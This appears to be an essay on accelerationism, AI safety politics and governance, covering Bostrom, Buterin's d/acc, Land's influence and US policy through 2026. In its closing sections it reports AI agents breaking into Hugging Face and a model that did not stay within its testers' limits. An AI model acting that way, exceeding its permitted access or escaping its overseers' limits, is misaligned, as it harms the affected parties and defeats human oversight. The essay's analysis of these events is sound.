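Competition corrects mistakes well when failures are small. If a restaurant poisons its customers, it closes, and other owners improve their hygiene. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is about failures so destructive that nobody would be left to learn from them.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one mostly by luck. Making a nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium and large industrial facilities. If anyone could have made one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, some angry or deranged person would soon have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

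Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, nobody can reliably stop states from doing the same, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use any weapon they had.

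A variety of developers then increases the danger. If each of 20 laboratories has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 200 laboratories it is about 87 per cent. A single, less careful project with a 5 per cent annual risk would therefore be less likely to cause such an accident than 20 careful laboratories.

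Bostrom's remedies would alarm Thiel. If a black ball is cheap enough for individuals to use, Bostrom thinks that stabilising the world would probably take extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones, while computers watch for forbidden activity and alert human officers. The name is a deliberate Orwellian joke. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that the same system could help a tyrant stay in power forever. But accelerationists have grounds for connecting AI safety with universal surveillance, because a leading thinker on AI risk did argue that some dangers might require it.

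How much surveillance would be needed to control AI depends on who can build it. As long as the most capable systems need enormous data centres, inspectors can monitor those sites without monitoring people's homes. If a laboratory publishes a system that anyone can turn into a weapon, monitoring data centres is no longer enough. Giving powerful AI to everybody, the accelerationists' favourite protection against central control, could therefore make mass surveillance through devices like the freedom tag more likely.

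Disasters also concentrate power, often faster than warnings do. Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. If an AI destroyed a city, the government would probably go further than licensing laboratories. Someone who fears that kind of government power should want modest safeguards now, if they make such a disaster less likely.

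### Leahy against Verdon

Verdon defended his view against the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, a debate on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. Verdon took a while to answer but eventually accepted that some perhaps should be.

This is a significant concession. A ban needs somebody to enforce it, so a general objection to central control rules out every ban. Once Verdon accepts one ban, he has to ask, like his opponents, how dangerous each technology is and how much power it would take to restrain it.

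Participants in the debate also argued about whether it would be wise to publish the designs of the F-16 fighter. Someone who downloaded the designs would still need a factory, engines and a trained pilot. Publishing a dangerous AI model would be more like giving away the aircraft itself, because anyone who downloads a finished model has the working product and needs only enough computers to run it.

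Leahy conceded less, partly because the conversation was mostly about Verdon's beliefs, but he said the two of them described the world in similar terms. He argued that competition needs limits, and that people can compete peacefully only because the state enforces the law, ultimately by force. Verdon, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, stressed growth, adaptability and the dangers of too much legislation and centralised control. Both can be right, since people need a state strong enough to stop a murderer and some way to restrain that state. Leahy's answer depends on keeping an AI regulator under similar restraint, and nobody has yet tested such a regulator on a superintelligence.

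### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin shares much of e/acc's enthusiasm, and he thinks delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead in the right direction. His essay pleased both sides. As 80,000 Hours remarked, Andreessen and an account that posts jokes about AI killing everyone both shared it.

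Before publishing it, he asked people online whether they would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay if a technology was too dangerous to release freely. He ran the poll on three platforms with three different candidates for the monopolist, and people overwhelmingly chose delay every time. His followers are not a random sample, and many of them came to cryptocurrency because they distrust central authorities. That makes the result more interesting, because one would expect these people to be suspicious of safeguards, yet they seem to have feared a monopolist more than a delay.

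He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025), the Chinese edition of his update a year later, he compares the result to democratic Switzerland, or to Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states. He doesn't want the kind of defence that medieval lords had in their castles.

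Most of his examples are practical safeguards that don't need a world government. Cleaner indoor air and open-source vaccines would protect people from an engineered disease without anyone having to watch every biologist. Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add corrections to posts, shows a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Cryptographers have developed proofs that let someone show a website they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

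But Buterin knows they would do little against a hostile superintelligence. For AI he would start with liability, so that people who build, deploy or use a harmful system have to pay for the damage. If that proved too weak, he would prepare a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would carry a lock that stopped it working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the signatories could not switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running.

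This design addresses much of the fear of tyranny, because the signatories could stop the machines but not use them. Verdon could fairly object that it still has central points of failure, since any one of the three bodies could halt the world's AI out of malice or incompetence. A government might also keep a secret store of chips without locks. But if the lock fails and everything stops, people lose time and money, and they can still repair the mistake.

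When Buterin debated Verdon on the a16z crypto show in March 2026, they spent about eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that people run on their own machines, and about eight on whether to slow AI down. Two months later, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

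Defence and attack are often hard to separate. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair the flaws or to break in. Under Buterin's programme, somebody must therefore decide which tools count as defensive, at least when public money pays for them, and this gives them some power, though much less than deciding who may own a computer would.

### Which safeguards need a master

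The charge that safeguards concentrate power is true of some and nearly empty against others.

| Safeguard | Who gains power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single international project | Whoever runs it | It has no rival to expose its mistakes |
| Licences to build | The licensing office and firms that already have a licence | Established firms can use it to keep others out |
| Testing | Hardly anyone, unless the tester can forbid a launch | Directors can ignore the results |
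| Liability | Injured people and the courts | It comes after the harm |
| Published evaluations | Customers, journalists and competitors | Some details would help attackers |
| Defensive technology | The people who use it | It may be too weak |

The accelerationists' argument is strongest against having a single project build superintelligence. Such a project might reduce the number of accidents and end the race, but its directors would have the only superintelligence, and nobody outside could check their claims.

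Licensing is less drastic, but existing companies often use it to keep out competitors. In many American states, a company that wants to open a hospital has to persuade officials that the area needs one, and existing hospitals can argue against it. Large AI companies could use AI licensing in the same way. Legislators can limit this by applying the rule only to the most powerful systems, publishing the criteria and letting applicants appeal to a court. However, a rule that covers only the largest systems may miss a small dangerous one.

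Liability gives no official the right to forbid anything. However, a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so legislators might require insurance, and competing insurers would then have their own reasons to inspect laboratories. No insurer could cover the end of civilisation, and no court would be left to award damages, so somebody probably does need the power to block a launch that could cause it.

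That power can still be narrow. A judge who blocks a merger doesn't get to run either company. Similarly, an AI inspector could have the right to delay a launch for a fixed time, with published reasons, but no right to use the system, copy it or choose who builds the next one. A corrupt or foolish inspector might delay a launch by six months for no good reason, but he wouldn't control a superintelligence that he could use to rule people.

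## How far these ideas have reached AI companies and governments

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that neoreaction "was stillborn". Its members wanted a competent elite to rule over ordinary people, but in 2016 American conservatives chose Donald Trump, who ran against elites and experts. Young people who wanted a shocking kind of conservatism joined the alt-right instead. Alexander also thought that journalists had exaggerated neoreaction's influence on technology companies, whose employees leaned Democratic by ten to one. He wrote that e/acc, without the toxic name, had "spread much further than the Landian version ever could".

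He wrote this before Trump returned to the White House in 2025 with J. D. Vance as vice-president. On a 2021 podcast, Vance had mentioned Yarvin while proposing that Trump fire mid-level civil servants and replace them with his own people. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* observes that the administration's inner circle includes religious conservatives, ethno-nationalists and a "tech right", much like the three wings that Land described in 2013. These groups came to power through elections, which neoreactionaries had given up on.

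So Alexander may have declared neoreaction dead too early, at least in terms of its access to power. But the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ronald Reagan's coalition had already joined churchgoers, nationalists and free-market businessmen decades before Spandrell drew up his list.

An investor might own Land's essays, joke online about acceleration, hold shares in AI companies and lobby against a safety law without the essays having influenced his lobbying. Good evidence of influence would be a document in which he gives Land's ideas as a reason, or a decision that his financial interests don't explain.

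### Land's return to public attention

In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson that people in the AI industry were trying to conjure demons and that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". When Compact asked Land about this, he said he had "no idea" how much influence he had there and wasn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry.

Land also rejected the idea that technology companies picked up a strange thought he had in the 1990s. In his view, a future machine intelligence influenced him, and he doesn't claim to have persuaded anybody.

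Land doesn't claim to have foreseen the politics either. He told Compact that Trump's return was "a shock" and that he was having to rethink his ideas. In his conversation with Lê, he said that the free-market economics of the Austrian school had only ever attracted "utterly powerless" dissidents, and that Yarvin had lost track of his own most important idea. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* quotes him as saying that the only agency people still have is "alignment", by which he meant cooperating with the process, roughly the opposite of what safety researchers mean by the word.

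Land has wealthy admirers. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a party welcoming him to San Francisco, held in a mansion that reportedly belonged to David Holz, who runs the image-generation company Midjourney. Guests included the singer Grimes and a co-founder of Sam Altman's Worldcoin. Land and Yarvin met for the first time and answered questions on stage, though Yarvin did most of the talking. One guest, Justin Murphy, said triumphantly, "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!" Land was gloomier. He still wanted the world to break up into tiny company-like states, but didn't think that was happening in the short term.

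VICE's reporter writes that Land's ideas have started to influence the policies of the most powerful people on Earth, but doesn't name a policy. d'Ancona claims that "every self-respecting tech bro" owns a well-thumbed copy of Land's collected writings, and that the people building our future are listening to him. These vivid claims don't measure how widely Land is read. The New Yorker's profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (February 2026) is better evidence that people believe his ideas, since some of the followers it describes ask whether they should hasten an AI takeover. These followers may have no say, however, over what AI laboratories do.

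People can be interested in Land without agreeing with him. Matt Southey, the guest on Manifold's *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*, wrote his doctoral dissertation on Land and works as an editor for an AI safety organisation. The Paris End (2026) reports on the launch of Lê's book about Land, held in a Melbourne church, where the first person the reporter followed inside wore a hammer-and-sickle T-shirt. Lê had written most of the book in 2017 and 2018, years before the newspapers took an interest.

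Andreessen's firm, a16z, discussed Land on its own show in October 2025. The episode's title, *Monitoring the Situation #3: Who Is Nick Land?* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they didn't expect their audience to know who Land was. Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes Lê as saying that Land's ideas have met politics and technology only "in distorted and partial forms".

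### Saints and slogans

Andreessen is the strongest link between Land and people with power. He advised Trump's transition team, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists Land as a "patron saint". But the list has more than fifty names, and nobody could follow all of them because their views conflict. It includes John Galt, a character in a novel, and Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons and wanted a world government to control them.

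Andreessen knows the accelerationist literature. In an August 2025 podcast, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he spent some time on the thermodynamic roots of e/acc and explained why he thinks AI is best understood as code. If he believes that, he has adopted Land's enthusiasm for speed without Land's reason for it, which is that Land expects AI to become much more than people's code.

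He also has simpler motives for opposing AI regulation, and would probably oppose it even if Land had written nothing. His firm invests in AI companies, and Science and Culture, drawing on Lê, reports that he moved to the Republicans because he thought a Democratic government was trying to dictate terms to Silicon Valley.

Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) considers how far men like Andreessen, Thiel and Musk believe what they say. It calls their ideologies self-serving but "not entirely in bad faith", which seems fair, because people often sincerely believe what they profit from believing. It also gives a useful example of belief and profit conflicting: in 2018 Google's employees revolted over a military contract, and the company declined to renew it, citing its principles on AI, but went after similar contracts once the protests died down. The essay explains all this without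 mentioning Land or Yarvin.

Favourite books are an even weaker guide to how technology leaders will act. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, examine why Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Altman all say they like the novels of Iain M. Banks. Banks was a socialist, and his novels describe a galactic society with no money, where vastly superior machines look after people and let them do as they please. The four men are among the richest in the world, and they are not trying to abolish wealth.

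Slogans are also weak evidence of influence. In 2023 investors and programmers added "e/acc" to their names on Twitter, which they could undo in a few seconds. That year Altman jokingly told Beff Jezos that Jezos could not "outaccelerate" him. A few months later Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

*Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of their voices. That same week his chip company, Extropic, announced that it had raised $14.1 million. Readers could now see that Verdon wanted civilisation to use far more computing power and also hoped to sell it, though this commercial interest doesn't refute his arguments about physics.

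### What researchers and the public want

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38 per cent chose faster than the current speed and about 35 per cent chose slower, so many researchers shared the accelerationist preference for faster progress. But about 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority, so many of those who preferred faster progress also wanted safeguards. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and they answered before AI agents could do much.

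The American public is more cautious. When Gallup polled 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, or none ever, and 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute may have chosen wording that helped its campaign, but Gallup also found that most people favoured caution.

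None of these polls asked people whether they would accept being replaced by machines. The closest estimate comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about his conversations with AI professionals on extinction. He recalled that more than 5 per cent had argued that human extinction by AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent that it would be good. His figures come from memory and only from his own conversations, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or more. But if one AI professional in twenty held either view, there would be some in every large laboratory.

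### Washington in 2025

Trump began his second term by revoking President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He cited jobs, American leadership, and a suspicion that large companies wanted regulation to keep out small ones, but didn't mention Yarvin or Land.

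In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, with China as the rival. The plan directs agencies to remove rules that slow AI down, speed up permits for data centres, and consider a state's AI laws when they hand out federal money. But it also recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Land would regard most of these safety measures as part of the Human Security System.

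Companies had asked for much of the rest. In a public submission to the government in March 2025, OpenAI proposed that federal policy should protect AI developers from a patchwork of state laws, and argued that such laws would help China catch up. The submission explains this part of the plan without reference to accelerationist philosophy, since complying with fifty sets of rules costs a company money whatever its ideology.

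Attempts to override those state laws had mixed results. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed that part on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that accelerationists did not control the federal government. In December Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten to withhold broadband money from some states.

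The industry also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Of these efforts, a16z's comes closest to accelerationism, because Andreessen has published a manifesto that gives moral reasons for the same policy, although he also had the most to gain from it.

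American governments of both parties have often left profitable new technologies alone, which makes the philosophy look even less necessary to explain a hands-off approach to AI. In 1997 the Clinton administration announced that private companies should lead the development of the internet and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on it. Land was then an obscure lecturer, and Yarvin wouldn't start his blog for another ten years.

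A more moderate claim is that e/acc may have made it easier for people in technology to dismiss caution, by giving them a joke, a name and a group to belong to. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to measure. Spike's *Nick Land November* doubts the larger claims. It reports that the *Financial Times* named Land as an intellectual influence on the Trump administration, and finds it absurd to credit any thinker with that. It instead blames weak regulation and a circular flow of money, in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI's models run on Nvidia's chips. On this view, fascination with an occult philosopher distracts people from ordinary exploitation.

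Other critics think the ideology matters more. Literary Hub's *The Real Technofascists of Silicon Valley* (2026) discusses Gil Duran's book *The Nerd Reich*, whose subtitle accuses Silicon Valley of a war on democracy. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, notes that critics of "technofascism" usually collect the most extreme opinions of its billionaires, such as Andreessen's enthusiasm for the Italian futurist Marinetti. He asks instead whether a new pattern of capitalist power is forming around the largest technology companies, a question that would matter even if the billionaires changed their opinions.

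### The pauses of 2026

In late July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI and Anthropic began to slow some of their work.

OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September it stopped training its most capable models again after another incident. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its testers' limits. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

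These decisions are better evidence than any manifesto, because a company that delays a product gives up sales. OpenAI cited its own incidents and test results as its reasons. Competition gave the company a reason to continue, so it can't explain why the company stopped, but fear of lawsuits and regulators might partly explain it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* lists his three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international agreement that includes authoritarian governments. He wanted capabilities to grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but did not ask for a moratorium.

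According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI as well. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but warned that a handful of companies must not control the technology. His warning resembles the accelerationists' fear that safeguards concentrate power, although Microsoft has its own reasons to want many suppliers.

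Some readers suspected Amodei of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives make the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, because banks obey their supervisors only when threatened with serious penalties. Karpf shares the accelerationists' suspicion of companies that ask for safeguards, but unlike them he concludes that AI needs more regulation, and he wants more of it than Amodei does.

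### Trump, Sacks and the brakes

Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Alberto quotes his reason, "whoever wins AI wins", in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. He was thinking about a contest between countries. Land would also oppose braking, but he expects the winner to be a machine and doesn't care which country comes out ahead.

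Alberto reports that the Chinese government dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. So the American and Chinese governments each described a slowdown as something that would help the other. Land predicts this race, but the governments describe it in the ordinary language of national power.

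The investor David Sacks, who had helped write the Action Plan, also attacked Amodei's motives. ChinaTalk's discussion of his reply covers whether product liability would be enough, and how an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. These are the milder accelerationist arguments, and the ones that appeal to people who have never heard of accelerationism. Politicians can tell voters that people will die if AI is delayed, but they can hardly argue for the more extreme view that humanity should give way to AI.

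Rao (2026) argues for a slowdown on accelerationist grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. He sums up his view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which resembles advice to soldiers that careful movements save time. If another attack like the one on Hugging Face led Congress to ban a whole type of system, the ban would delay AI more than a few weeks of extra testing that could have prevented the attack. Someone who wants powerful AI as soon as possible therefore has a reason to support safeguards if they prevent a disaster that would delay it longer.

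Opposition to AI had meanwhile grown well beyond the people who worry about superintelligence. Jasmine Sun, a guest on ChinaTalk, says a public already angry about data centres began to take safety seriously after the Hugging Face attack. She also says Senator Bernie Sanders probably did more than anyone to convince the left that the danger was real. Nate Soares appeared on Tucker Carlson's show less than a year after another guest had presented Land there as a guide to the demons in AI. Land's fame may have helped his opponents more than his allies, since the public mostly heard of him as a reason to be frightened.

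### The accord and its aftermath

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

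An accelerationist could welcome the accord's lack of enforcement, but so could any company that wanted credit for restraint without a law. The outside auditor looks more like a weak version of Amodei's first step than anything e/acc has asked for. If the accord reflects anyone's influence, it reflects that of the companies, which could sign it without giving up much.

The argument then moved to Congress. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. *AI #191: The Hackening Begins*, a weekly newsletter on AI, describes it as similar to a bill called the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a less burdensome version. *AI #196: The Return* reports that by late November senators were calling for action and OpenAI had proposed measuring the pace of progress by tracking how well each company's models predict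 text during their first stage of training. It also reports that critics had begun to accuse Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, of "Handoverism", meaning a plan that ends with people handing power to AIs. The charge had once applied to a few theorists of succession. Amodei replied at length.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, saying that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. He wanted Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The share price rose about 7 per cent that morning, though index funds had to buy the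 shares that day anyway.

The same article quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which the company warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies risk lawsuits if they mislead investors in such a document, so it is much better evidence of their reasons than an essay or a post on X. Anthropic says it accepted some competitive disadvantage for the sake of safeguards, but the amount was small. The new delay was six weeks, whereas Amodei had written in October that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

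The dispute over state laws was still going on at the end of the year. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum and opposed a broad ban on stricter state rules. Its author thinks that Anthropic's precautions are still woefully inadequate, and that its race towards superintelligence encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that Anthropic is racing, but defends this as a way to spread good practices, because rivals copy whatever helps Anthropic recruit staff and win customers. He is also arguing from competition, but in defence of safeguards.
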